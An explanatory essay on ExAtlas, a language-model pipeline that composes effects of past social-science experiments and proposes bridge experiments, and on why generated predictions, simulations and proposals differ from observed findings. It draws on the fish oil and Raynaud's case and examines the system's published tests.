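# Experiments generated by language models to connect existing studies, and the risk of treating generated findings as evidence

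## What is a generated experiment, and why is it not a finding?

A generated experiment is a study that a language model has proposed and nobody has carried out. Researchers have begun to apply language models to the scientific literature. A typical system takes an archive of past experiments and their measured effects, looks for places where the studies fail to connect, and describes new experiments that would connect them. Some systems also predict a numerical result for the new experiment, and a few write the whole paper. The output can look much like the input because both consist of sentences about what affects what, so a reader who sees one of these sentences out of context may have no way to tell whether anyone ran the experiment.

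Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, ExAtlas, in *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments*. They built it for the social and behavioural sciences. In their example, someone wants to know whether a 15-minute mindfulness break before an exam improves the performance of first-generation college students, the first in their families to attend. Perhaps no past study tests exactly that, but the archive may hold studies of shorter mindfulness exercises before tasks, of study-skills support for first-generation students, and of brief contemplative practices in academic settings. If the new question falls among those studies, their results might indicate its answer. The example illustrates the method and is not based on actual exam scores.

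### What an experiment measures

In the mindfulness study, the break is the treatment, which is what the experimenter changes, and the exam score is the outcome. The treatment effect is the difference in average score between the students who took the break and those who did not. If the first group averages 74 points and the second 71, the effect is 3 points. This difference can be attributed to the break only if a coin toss, or its equivalent, decided who took it. If the students had chosen for themselves, the more diligent ones might have signed up, and their diligence could explain the 3 points. Random assignment makes the groups comparable except for chance differences, which matter less as the groups grow.

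Researchers can't directly compare an effect of three points on one exam with an effect of half a grade on another, so they convert treatment effects to a common scale. They usually do this by dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores in this course have a standard deviation of 12 points, the three-point effect becomes an effect size of 3 divided by 12, or 0.25.

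Once effects are on a common scale, researchers can pool them in a meta-analysis, which averages the effects of several studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Marine Oil Supplements for Arthritis Pain*, for example, covers 42 trials, 30 of them with complete data on pain, and reports an average effect of −0.24, meaning that patients on marine oil had less pain by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from −0.42 to −0.07. The average combines different types of arthritis. The 22 trials in rheumatoid arthritis gave −0.21, while the five in osteoarthritis gave an interval from −0.57 to 0.24, wide enough to include a benefit, no effect or some harm. All the data in the average came from patients who took capsules and reported their pain.

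Before averaging, ExAtlas uses embeddings to identify which past studies lie near a new one. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A ten-minute breathing exercise before a test would lie near the mindfulness break, while a cash bonus for factory workers would lie far from it. But the distance only measures how similar the descriptions are. Two breathing exercises can have nearly the same description and quite different effects if one group of students had already sat a practice exam and nobody recorded it.

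### Design, prediction, simulation, observation

A system working on the mindfulness question might propose a design in which first-generation students try a five-minute breathing exercise before a graded quiz. A proposed design is a bridge experiment when a language model proposes it to connect a study to earlier studies from which that study cannot yet be derived. People can judge without any data whether anyone could run the experiment, what it would cost, and whether the answer would matter. The design may also point to a real gap in the literature, or only to a gap in the archive if somebody already ran the study and the archive lacks it. But the design provides no evidence about whether breathing exercises help anyone pass a quiz.

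The wording of a generated experiment can make it look like a finding. ExAtlas instructs its language model to state each bridge experiment simply, as variable A positively or negatively impacting variable B. A proposal in that form would read something like "brief breathing exercises positively impact quiz scores". This is worded as a finding, but the model guessed the direction of the effect.

A predicted result is a direction or number that someone has worked out for an experiment without running it. One way to get a prediction is to ask a language model directly, but ExAtlas uses composition, which takes a weighted average of the effects of nearby past experiments. With invented numbers, if three nearby experiments had effects of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, and their weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prediction for the mindfulness break would be 0.22. Such a prediction can be useful, and how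 useful depends on how often the method's earlier predictions proved correct when tested. But the 0.22 is based only on three old results and the assumption that effects change smoothly from one study to nearby ones. The calculation would not show whether that assumption fails for first-generation students before an exam.

In a simulated experiment, language models, which researchers call simulated participants, answer a study's questions in place of people. Some receive a text saying that they have just had a mindfulness break, others do not, and the researcher compares the two sets of answers as if students had given them. The results include averages and margins of error, as they would in a real experiment, but those margins apply only to the model's answers. Running ten thousand more simulated students gives a more precise estimate of how the model's answers change with the text, but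 doesn't show how much students' answers would change. A mindfulness break is supposed to work on a nervous person in the fifteen minutes before an exam, and a simulated participant is only told that the break happened.

To observe a result, somebody has to recruit students, randomise them, run the breaks and mark the exams. The result can easily be wrong, because the sample may be too small or students in the control group may hear about the breathing exercises and try them at home. Even a sound result covers only those students under those conditions. A careful prediction may well be closer to the truth than a sloppy trial with twelve people. But only the trial's result can contradict everything written beforehand, because the scores depend on how the breaks affected the students rather than on what anyone has published about breaks.

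A "generated finding" is a statement about what an experiment shows that comes from a model rather than an observation. The term covers predictions, simulations, and numbers invented without any calculation. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues ask readers to treat their bridge experiments as candidate research directions "rather than validated scientific claims", and to check the literature and gather data before using them.

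### Why connect studies at all

Zhang and colleagues start from what the sociologist Duncan Watts in 2017 called the "incoherency problem". Watts argued that social science has many theories of the same thing, each plausible alone, that do not fit together. His example was two famous models of how fads and riots take off, one published by a sociologist in 1978 and the other by three economists in 1992. Both explain how a small shock can change the behaviour of a whole crowd, but if the assumptions of either model are true, the other model is false. Hardly anyone had noticed this in more than twenty years. Watts did not expect more data to solve the problem, because journals reward novelty and hardly anyone gets credit for reconciling two frameworks. He favoured starting from practical problems and seeing which theories hold up when applied to them.

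*Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, by Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, gives a more detailed diagnosis that is specific to experiments. (Its co-authors include Watts and James Evans; Evans later worked on ExAtlas.) The title refers to the cognitive scientist Allen Newell, who complained in 1973 that psychologists kept asking nature yes-or-no questions and never combined the answers into a larger understanding. Almaatouq and colleagues think this is still true, and they blame how researchers design studies. An experimenter testing a theory varies the conditions it mentions but must also set all the others, such as the task, the pay or the time limit, and often does so arbitrarily and without recording why. That may be harmless in physics, but in studies of people the conditions a theory leaves out often affect the results, and they interact.

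When two laboratories disagree, nobody can say whether they studied different conditions, whether two theories conflict, or whether one of the results is wrong. The running example is group synergy, the question of whether people working together outperform the same number working separately. A century of experiments includes studies in which groups do better because members share information and correct each other's errors, and studies in which they do worse because of loafing, groupthink and quarrels. There is no agreed way to measure how much any two of these experiments differ.

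Meta-analysis does not remove this difficulty, because it starts after the studies are finished and cannot change their designs. Almaatouq and colleagues point to a pooled analysis of more than 400 studies of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented. Critics objected that it had not dealt properly with unpublished null results, weak studies, or differences between the studies. Public registries and analysis plans fixed in advance can help with the first two problems. The third requires a common description of what each study did, which these studies never had.

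Their alternative, integrative experiment design, starts with a common description of the possible experiments. Researchers list every dimension along which experiments on a question could vary, so that each possible experiment has a location, and then choose locations to test. Eight yes-or-no dimensions give 256 possible experiments, twenty give more than a million, and group synergy might need upwards of fifty dimensions, so researchers can't run every experiment. One solution is to run a small random batch, fit a statistical model to the results, and use the model to predict the result of every experiment not yet run. Researchers then use the predictions to choose the next batch to run, rather than treating them as results.

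ExAtlas instead starts with an archive of studies that nobody designed to be comparable, so it is open to the objection that Almaatouq and colleagues raise against meta-analysis. If no one recorded an experiment's time limit, an embedding of the paper's text can't contain it. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by including a term in their formula for the possible error to cover factors that the embedding misses. ExAtlas also makes no prediction when a new study is too far from the old ones. These precautions are sensible, but they do not recover what the original experimenters left out.

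### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The hope that published papers together contain knowledge none of their authors has long predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a method for finding such knowledge, now called literature-based discovery. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) explains the logic. One group of papers shows that A influences B, and another shows that B influences C. If the two groups never cite each other, and no other paper cites them together, quite possibly nobody has noticed that A might influence C.

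Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold sends the blood vessels of the fingers into spasm. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, retraces his search. In the literature on Raynaud's, Swanson found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and less flexible red cells than normal, so he looked at papers on those properties of blood whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Among them were reports that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. He collected 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood and 34 on how such changes might help Raynaud's patients. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help them, which no one had suggested in print.

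At that point Swanson had a hypothesis and an argument for it. Swanson and Smalheiser say that bringing two literatures together is meant only to call attention to a link that may be worth investigating, not to "prove" it. In April 1988, Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of the link Swanson had proposed. Swanson welcomed the trial as support for the method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989).

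The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes how researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither patients nor assessors knew who was taking which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed the onset of an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the kind that occurs on its own, cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit.

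Swanson's hypothesis was about Raynaud's patients in general, and only a trial could narrow it to some of them. The trial was small, and others were slow to follow. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a meta-analysis of treatments for Raynaud's, found 20 randomised trials, of which only three concerned essential fatty acids of any kind.

One success also doesn't show how many equally neat chains lead to no real effect. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that shared connections with Raynaud's in the medical literature, including known associations, by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th. Chains can also suggest the wrong effect, or two opposite effects. Swanson and Smalheiser describe seven cases, and later research supported the hypothesis in several of them; for magnesium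 and migraine, more than a dozen groups reported supporting results. But for indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, there was already clinical evidence that it might protect against Alzheimer's disease, while the indirect links they found suggested that it might make patients' thinking worse. Reading more papers about the links would not have settled which effect was larger.

*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) reviews twenty years of this work and describes the same practical difficulty. Software had made candidate links much easier to find, but checking them still required independent experiments such as clinical trials. Developers mostly tested their systems by seeing whether they could rediscover the fish oil and magnesium links. To test a new link, they had to wait for an experimenter to take an interest in it.

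## How does a pipeline find a gap between studies and propose experiments to fill it?

ExAtlas represents each study as a point and counts a new study as connected to the old ones if some weighted average of their points is close to its own. If no average is close enough, the archive has a gap there, and a language model proposes experiments to fill it. Zhang and colleagues give the formulas and the full text of their prompts, so a reader can follow a study through the procedure and see which steps use measured results and which use only descriptions.

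### Turning a study into a point

One of the archives that ExAtlas uses comes from *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with language models in place of people. In these scenario-based experiments, participants read about a situation, such as a vacancy and two applicants, and answer questions about it. Zhang and colleagues count more experiments (360) in their management and psychology set, probably because one study can measure several effects. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which draws on the same collection, lists 372 effects from 78 studies, with as many as 25 from a single study. A point in ExAtlas therefore seems to represent one comparison within a study rather than the whole study.

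The system records each experiment's treatment, outcome, context and measured effect. For the mindfulness study, these would be a 15-minute break, an exam score, first-generation students about to sit the exam, and whatever difference the experimenters found. OpenAI's o3 then fills out the descriptions, so some of the words that determine a study's position come from a language model and not from the original paper. If o3 misdescribes a treatment, the study ends up in the wrong place, even if the experimenters measured its effect well.

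Next, an embedding model turns the treatment description and the outcome description each into a list of numbers. ExAtlas joins the two lists and appends their elementwise product, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, a treatment at (1, 3) and an outcome at (2, 1) would have the product (2, 3), and the experiment's point would be (1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3).

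The product records which treatment goes with which outcome. Suppose one experiment tests whether breathing exercises raise exam scores and another tests whether cash bonuses raise factory output. Swapping their outcomes gives a different pair of experiments, on whether breathing exercises raise factory output and whether bonuses raise exam scores. If ExAtlas only joined the two lists, both pairs would have the same average, because each pair contains the same treatments and outcomes. Using the product gives the two pairs different averages.

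The position of a study's point does not depend on the measured effect. Context can influence it only through the wording of the treatment and the outcome, so studies of quite different people can have the same point.

### Testing whether the archive reaches a new study

Zhang and colleagues use "target" for the study they want to connect. ExAtlas measures the distance from the target to every candidate in the archive and keeps as sources those within 1.5 times the median distance, up to the 30 nearest. It then computes non-negative weights, adding up to one, that bring the weighted average of the source points as close as possible to the target. A small ridge penalty, which discourages uneven weights, keeps the calculation stable.

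Suppose, for example, that the archive has only two experiments, each a point in two dimensions. B is at (2, 0) and had a measured effect of 0.2, while C is at (0, 2) and had a measured effect of 0.4. A target at (1, 1) is halfway between them, so weights of one half each reproduce it exactly. The target is therefore composable, and its estimated effect is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.4, or 0.3. This example leaves out the filter and the penalty, which would barely change the numbers.

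A target at (3, 3) lies beyond both B and C. The closest permitted average of the two is still (1, 1), which leaves a distance of 2.83, called the residual. If the weights did not have to add up to one, ExAtlas could have used weights of 1.5 each. B and C would then reproduce (3, 3) exactly and yield an estimate of 0.9, more than twice any measured value. The rules on weights let the method fill in between experiments but not extend a trend past them.

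Embedding distances have no natural unit, so ExAtlas scales 2.83 by dividing it by the median distance from the target to its sources. That median is 3.16, the distance from (3, 3) to both B and C, so the ratio is 0.89. The best average is therefore hardly closer to the target than a typical single study. ExAtlas accepts a target only if its ratio is at most 0.482 (an appendix to the paper gives the limit as 0.462), so (3, 3) is a gap. Zhang and colleagues chose the limit to balance prediction accuracy against the share of experiments that pass.

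They also prove a limit on how wrong a composed estimate can be:

error ≤ L × r + (H ÷ 2) × s + 2δ

Here r is the residual, and L is the steepest rate at which effects change from one experiment to its neighbours. The term s is the average squared distance of the sources from the point where their average lands, calculated with the same weights. H is the limit on how sharply the effects can curve, and δ is the most that factors missing from the description can contribute. If effects rose along a straight slope, the sources on one side of the average would be too high by as much as those on the other side were too low, and the errors would cancel. Only curvature, distance from the target and missing factors can make the estimate wrong.

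Nobody knows L, H or δ for mindfulness breaks, so the formula can't supply a margin of error for an actual prediction. It also uses distances between the experiments' underlying mechanisms, which nobody can observe. Zhang and colleagues assume that text embeddings roughly preserve those distances, but acknowledge that text alone can't prove this.

The formula exposes a weakness in the ratio test. The test limits only r, and only relative to the distance to the sources, so scattered sources make it easier to pass. A target at (2, 2) is 1.41 from the nearest average of B and C and 2 from each of them, so the ratio is 0.71 and the target is a gap. If the sources move to (20, 0) and (0, 20) and the target to (11, 11), the residual is still 1.41, but the sources are now 14.2 away. The ratio falls to 0.10 and the target passes, even though its sources are seven times as far away and s has risen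 from 2 to 200. Taking only the 30 nearest candidates helps in crowded parts of the archive, but in a thinly studied area even those may be far away.

### Link, conflict or gap

When a target passes the test, ExAtlas compares the composed estimate with the effect that the target's experimenters observed. If both point in the same direction, the result is a link, meaning that the target fits with earlier evidence, and the weights show which studies it fits with. If they point in opposite directions, the result is a conflict, and a language model proposes a theory to explain it. If the target fails the test, ExAtlas makes no prediction and treats the target as a gap.

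Suppose somebody has run the experiment at (1, 1), where the estimate is 0.3. An observed effect of 0.25 counts as a link, and −0.25 counts as a conflict. Because only the direction matters, 0.02 also counts as a link, though most researchers would call that a failed prediction. The target at (3, 3) is a gap regardless of what its experimenters found.

So ExAtlas can distinguish a link from a conflict only when someone has already run the target experiment. This was the case for the archived studies on which Zhang and colleagues tried it, but not for the mindfulness break. For that experiment, the system could return an estimate or report a gap, but it would have no result to check an estimate against. Of ExAtlas's outputs, conflicts have the most support from data, because the effects on both sides were measured. The explanation of a conflict lacks the same support because a model generates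 it.

### A conflict about hiring

At the normal limit, the management and psychology experiments produced no conflicts. Zhang and colleagues loosened the limit by half and found 13. Their main example concerns age and hiring. In the target experiment, an older candidate received stronger recommendations than a younger one for a job in a competitive department that needed creativity. The archive had results for three other situations. Being older also helped in a cooperative department that needed stability, but it hurt in a cooperative department that needed creativity and in a competitive one that needed stability.

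Composition was almost bound to get this wrong. The four situations form the corners of a square, with creativity and stability along one side and cooperation and competition along the other. The two corners next to the target each differ from it in one respect, and age has a negative effect in both. The nearest average lies halfway between those two corners, so the estimate is clearly negative, but the observed effect was positive. The method relies on effects changing gradually from one experiment to the next, and here the effect reverses at every step around the square. The ratio for such a square is 0.71, well above the normal limit and close to the loosened one, which may be why the conflict appeared only under the loosened limit.

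Zhang and colleagues then had o3 propose an explanation. In its theory, "Stereotype Fit-Context Alignment", the effect of age depends on both the type of department and its climate. One of two human experts, working without the system's output, had missed the reversal. The other had suggested that industry might explain the disagreement, but industry accounted for only part of it. Both experts judged o3's theory plausible and useful when they saw it.

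*Discrimination in Selection Decisions* (Lee, Pitesa and colleagues, 2015) had already tested this exact combination of factors and predicted the reversal, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two-by-two table as hidden and write that earlier research had treated the two factors as separable. In the 2015 paper's fourth experiment, 121 men imagined that they had just joined either a product design department, where creativity matters most, or a corporate strategy department, where stability does. Half read that the department was competitive and half that it was cooperative. Each man then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely he would be to recommend hiring each of two applicants, aged 25 and 50.

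| Job needs | Climate | Rating of 25-year-old | Rating of 50-year-old | Effect of greater age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Competitive | 3.27 | 5.89 | +2.62 |
| Creativity | Cooperative | 6.30 | 4.00 | −2.30 |
| Stability | Competitive | 5.97 | 3.50 | −2.47 |
| Stability | Cooperative | 4.21 | 6.12 | +1.91 |

All four directions match those in ExAtlas. Lee and colleagues explained them by self-interest combined with stereotypes. People tend to think of the young as creative and the old as dependable, and they want able colleagues but weak rivals. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Are You Discriminating Without Realising It?*, one of the researchers describes the same pattern in their experiments on race. Participants chose to work with whoever the stereotype favoured and to compete against whoever it did not.

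Zhang and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, and all four effects very probably come from Lee and colleagues' third experiment. The collection that Cui and colleagues assembled includes management studies, and the list in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* has one with 122 participants in four conditions, which matches that experiment. If so, ExAtlas held back one of the experiment's four effects, found that it disagreed with the other three, and had o3 reconstruct a theory that Lee and colleagues had already published. That is a fair check that the method can detect an interaction when one exists, but it is not a convincing example of a contradiction that nobody had noticed in the literature.

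o3 did add one thing. It proposed that the reversal depends on what the competition is about, with accountability for results favouring older candidates and speed favouring younger ones. Lee and colleagues did not vary this, so it is an untested hypothesis, and a reasonably specific one. Zhang and colleagues say themselves that the module generates explanations without verifying them, and that the next step is to run the experiments it suggests.

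The distinction between predicted and observed results is also unclear in the prompt for this step. The prompt opens with "I ran an experiment on humans and found", followed by a result slot labeled "Predicted result based on composition". It then lists the results of the contributing experiments under the heading of prior literature. Taken literally, the prompt presents a calculated result to o3 as something observed in people, and it omits the real observation that caused the conflict. The label could be a mistake, because Zhang and colleagues elsewhere describe the step as reconciling the estimate with the observed effect, and the explanation in the hiring case addresses the observed effect. But a model that sees only the finished prompt can't tell that the result was calculated.

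### Proposing a bridge

Among the targets that fail the test, Zhang and colleagues try to bridge only isolated experiments, meaning those that other experiments cannot compose and that cannot help to compose others. A language model receives one of these targets and a list of related studies, then proposes one or more new experiments. ExAtlas turns the proposals into points as it does for any other experiment, repeats the test on the old and new points together, and checks whether the share of isolated experiments has fallen. The process repeats until the target becomes composable or the system reaches a set number of steps.

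Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 in this role, and DeepSeek-R1 performed best. The first round connected nearly all the isolated experiments that could be connected, and later rounds added little, so the paper's results come from a single round. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining isolated experiments to their incomplete collection, which leaves some experiments with nothing to link to. Some gaps in the atlas may therefore exist only because the collection is missing studies that have already been done.

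The prompt first gives the model the role of a professor of management and psychology who mainly runs experiments. It presents the target as a question about how one variable affects another, without the answer, and states that the existing literature does not lead to the target. It then provides the related studies. The model must propose experiments that, combined with earlier evidence, form a coherent path towards "linking, justifying and motivating" the target. The proposals should be testable, concise and creative, with concrete details. The model may choose how many experiments to propose, but must not repeat any on a list of known ones.

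Three further instructions shape the results most. The model should try to state each proposal as one variable positively or negatively affecting another. It should avoid complications such as moderators, which are conditions that change the size or direction of an effect, unless a link requires them, and avoid theories or experiments that contradict the existing evidence.

The related studies go into the prompt as a list separated by semicolons, and the proposed experiments come out in the same format, with no reasons or references attached. Nothing in the text marks which list describes work that somebody has done, so software can keep the two apart only if its developers add a label.

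### What the instructions rule out

A statement that A positively or negatively affects B leaves out the possibility that A has no effect. It also leaves out effects that rise and then fall, as when a short break refreshes students but a long one takes away revision time. Both outcomes are common in real experiments, and people who run the bridge can still observe them, but the model will rarely propose an experiment to test for them. The statement also doesn't include the size of the effect, so a bridge provides no effect size for composition to average.

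Discouraging moderators is practical, since simple experiments cost less to run and are easier to place on the map. But moderators often explain why studies seem to disagree. In the hiring case, the effect of age depends entirely on moderators, and averaged over all four situations it almost disappears, at −0.06 points on the seven-point scale. A simple bridge stating that age raises or lowers hiring recommendations would miss this dependence. ExAtlas looks for moderators when it explains a conflict but discourages them when it fills a gap, even though a gap may exist because two groups of researchers worked under different conditions. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease would also fit the prompt's simple form, but the trial found that the benefit depended on the kind of Raynaud's.

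The instruction against contradicting existing evidence is the most restrictive. It makes some sense for a tool meant to connect studies, because a proposal that contradicts the related studies would hardly connect them. But it also treats those studies as correct, and many published findings are not. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* reports that a team retested findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences and could replicate only about half, often with weaker effects. If one of the related studies in the prompt does not replicate, the most valuable proposal would be an experiment that challenges it, which the instruction rules out.

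The request to justify the target adds to this. A researcher who wants to learn whether a mindfulness break works would look for an experiment whose result depends on whether it does, while one told to justify the mindfulness study would look for steps that lead up to it. The prompt withholds the target's result, which prevents the model from working backwards from the answer. But the model still has to write steps that lead to a study chosen in advance, and a fluent model can probably do that for most studies.

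### Closing a gap with descriptions alone

B and C alone could not reproduce the target at (3, 3). If the model proposes a bridge experiment, D, whose description is placed at (4, 4), D is on the far side of the target, so the three experiments now surround it. Weights of 1/6 on B, 1/6 on C and 2/3 on D reproduce (3, 3) exactly. The ratio drops from 0.89 to 0, and ExAtlas classes the target as composable. This can happen before anyone has recruited a participant for D, because the test uses only the positions of the points, which depend only on the descriptions, and D has a description as soon as the model writes one.

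Experiment D now has two-thirds of the weight, but nobody ran it, so the calculation still cannot produce an estimate. B and C together contribute 0.1, and the rest is two-thirds of D's effect, which is unknown. The proof of the limit on the error assumes that random assignment made the groups comparable in every source experiment, so that the difference between them estimates the effect. D had no groups, so the limit doesn't apply either.

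A bridge can pass the test without surrounding the target. If the model's proposal lands at (2, 2), the closest average to (3, 3) puts all the weight on the proposal and none on B or C. The residual is 1.41 and the ratio is 0.45, which is low enough to pass. The target then connects only to the proposal, and the measured results in the archive contribute nothing. A near-copy of the target would score even better. The prompt forbids copies of listed experiments, but it cannot prevent near-copies.

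The weights are more useful as a guide to what to run. A weight of two-thirds means that D's result would largely determine the estimate for the target, so D is the experiment to run first. But anyone prepared to run D should consider running the target instead, since that would measure its effect directly, without an average. Most targets in the archive have already been run. A bridge is worth running if the target is too expensive or too risky to run, or if the same bridge would connect several isolated studies. The loop measures progress by the share of experiments that remain isolated. This measure favours bridges that connect several studies, but it doesn't include the cost of the experiments.

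## How has ExAtlas been tested, and what do the tests show?

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ExAtlas, separately tested its predictions, its explanations of conflicts and its proposals for bridge experiments. They checked the predictions against effects observed in experiments. They had no such observations for the explanations and proposals, so they asked people to judge them. They published their paper in May 2026 and revised it in October, adding a second archive and stronger comparisons. All the published tests so far appear to be their own.

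### Why a weighted average should come close

Before any test on data, a mathematical proof supports composition. It shows that a composed estimate is off by at most L × r + (H ÷ 2) × s + 2δ, and it handles the three terms one at a time.

The weighted average lands at a point M, a distance r from the target. Effects change by at most L per unit of distance, so the target's effect differs from the effect at M by at most L × r.

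The next step compares the effect at M with the average effect of the sources. Effects can be pictured as heights in a landscape, with a flat, possibly tilted, sheet laid against the ground at M. If the ground followed the sheet, the weighted average of the sources' heights would equal the height at M, because M is the weighted average of their positions. But the ground can curve away from the sheet. By Taylor's theorem, a standard result of calculus, the gap at each source is at most half of H times the source's squared distance from M, where H is the limit on curvature. The weighted average of these gaps is therefore at most (H ÷ 2) × s. Missing factors could also raise the target's effect by up to δ and lower the sources' average by up to δ, which adds 2δ to the limit.

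In the earlier example with experiments B and C, the target at (1, 1) had an estimated effect of 0.3, a residual of 0 and an s of 2. Suppose that δ is 0.05. If H is 0.1, the error is at most 0.2, so the true effect lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and must be positive. If H is 0.3, the error could reach 0.4 and the true effect might be slightly negative, even though the archive looks the same as when H is 0.1.

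The proof rests on five assumptions, and a reader can check only some of them. The original papers usually make clear whether the source experiments randomised their participants. ExAtlas measures how close the target is to the weighted average, though only in terms of the text. Nobody can check the assumptions about smoothness, missing factors and the match between text and mechanism, so the May version seems to overstate what can be checked when it calls each part of the limit "empirically diagnosable".

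The limit also covers only true effects, while an archive contains measured effects. With 30 people in each group, chance typically moves a measured effect by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This error adds to the three parts in the formula, although averaging over many sources reduces it.

Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail, and one large experiment shows how. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay and Rand (2025) studied games in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. The treatment let players punish one another. Across 360 versions of the game, which differed in 14 features, 7,100 participants made 147,618 decisions. Punishment consistently increased contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss. Some features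 also changed the influence of others. For example, the extent to which a longer game made punishment more effective depended on whether players could communicate.

In ExAtlas, most of those 360 versions would have almost the same point if they were described only as showing that punishment affects earnings. A weighted average of them would then hide the reversal. But the study also gives some support to the idea behind composition, because models trained on the results predicted new versions of the game better than human forecasters did, including researchers. MIT Sloan (2026) describes the patterns as complex but stable enough to learn from. Those models could use all 14 features because the experimenters had planned and recorded them, whereas ExAtlas has only the details that old papers happen to include.

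### Predicting experiments that people had already run

Testing ExAtlas on data is more important because nobody can check some of its assumptions directly. Zhang and colleagues removed one experiment at a time from the archive, treated it as the target, and used the others as possible sources. If ExAtlas accepted the target, they compared its estimate, made without using the observed effect, with the effect the original experimenters had observed.

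The tests used two archives, one of 360 management and psychology experiments and one of 1,580 findings from education research. ExAtlas accepted 59 targets from the first and 531 from the second. It predicted the right direction for all 59 management and psychology targets and for 95.9% of the education targets. The predictions also ranked the effects fairly well by size, with a Spearman correlation of 0.830 for management and psychology and 0.709 for education (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

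Comparisons with other methods help show where this accuracy comes from. The May version, which covered only management and psychology, accepted 72 targets and compared ExAtlas with four alternatives. Three used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, to predict each effect, giving it either no past studies, the single most similar study, or up to 20 of the studies that ExAtlas had selected as sources. The fourth used the answers of simulated participants from Cui and colleagues' replication project.

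| Method (May version, 72 targets) | Right direction | Average miss | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no past studies | 70.8% | 1.19 | 0.39 |
| Language model, most similar study | 79.2% | 1.19 | 0.47 |
| Language model, ExAtlas's sources | 87.5% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Simulated participants | 83.1% | 1.67 | 0.62 |
| ExAtlas composition | 98.6% | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Giving GPT-5.4 the sources that ExAtlas had selected raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 87.5%, so ExAtlas does select relevant studies. A simple weighted average of those studies was even more accurate, although GPT-5.4 may have had the advantage of reading some of the target papers during training.

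ExAtlas predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size. Its predictions of size missed by 0.74 on average, which is large if the effects are in standard deviations, since the mindfulness effect in the opening example was only 0.25. A few predictions must also have been very far off, because the average squared miss was 2.35, and its square root, 1.53, is about twice the average miss. These estimates would be a poor guide to how many participants a study needs, because that number depends on the size of the effect expected.

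Another weakness of the May version is that Zhang and colleagues reported no separate set of experiments for choosing the limit for accepting targets, which they set by maximising a combination of accuracy and the share of experiments accepted. A limit tuned on the test data will look better than it is. The October revision seems to fix this. They evaluated 288 of the 360 experiments, apparently keeping the other 72 for choosing the limit, and the result held up, with 59 right out of 59. That is still a small number, and a method with a true accuracy of 95% would get 59 out of 59 about one time in twenty.

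### Close relatives in the archive

Many of the 360 management and psychology entries come from the same studies, which is a harder problem to dismiss. When ExAtlas removes one entry, the others from that study may stay in the archive.

A study might measure whether mindfulness breaks affect exam scores, concentration and confidence in the same group of students. Concentration and confidence would be close neighbours of the exam score, and the effects on all three would probably be in the same direction. If calmer students happened to be in the mindfulness group, all three effects would be too high. An estimate for exam scores based on the other two would look accurate partly because all three shared the same error. For a new question, such as the one about first-generation students, there would be no results from the same participants to base an estimate on.

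Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem. One of the comparison methods in the October version averages the nearest experiments, and they exclude other findings from the target's own study from that average. They mention no such exclusion for ExAtlas. The hiring example suggests there was none, at least when they looked for conflicts, because the target and its three prior results very probably came from the same experiment by Lee and colleagues.

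If so, ExAtlas had an advantage over the method it beat. Zhang and colleagues take its lead over the plain average as evidence that the weights matter, not only the choice of neighbours. That could be true, but access to findings from the same study might also explain the lead. They could easily check this by removing whole studies instead of single entries, running the test again, and reporting how many of the 59 targets ExAtlas still accepts.

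The descriptions may also have hinted at the results. OpenAI's o3 wrote the fuller descriptions after reading the original papers, which report the results. Human annotators checked 50 of these descriptions and found all of them accurate, but an accurate description can still hint at the answer, for example by calling a treatment "supportive" because the paper found that it helped. The description of a study that nobody has run would contain no such hints, because there is no paper to read. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but checking the descriptions for accuracy would not necessarily have revealed it.

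### What the 98% covers

The October version's main result is that ExAtlas recovers the direction of the effect in 98% of cases. That figure averages 100% on 59 management and psychology targets with 95.9% on 531 education targets, giving the two groups equal weight. Across all 590 targets, ExAtlas was right on about 568, or 96%.

The 98% figure also leaves out most of the experiments. ExAtlas accepted about a fifth of the 288 management and psychology targets and about a third of the education targets, and made no prediction for the rest. Declining to predict is a strength, since a language model will predict the result of any experiment it is asked about. But it means the figure covers only experiments that closely resemble others. In May, Zhang and colleagues warned readers not to extend the result to targets beyond the archive. The limitations section of the October version no longer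 includes that warning, although it applies equally to the revised result.

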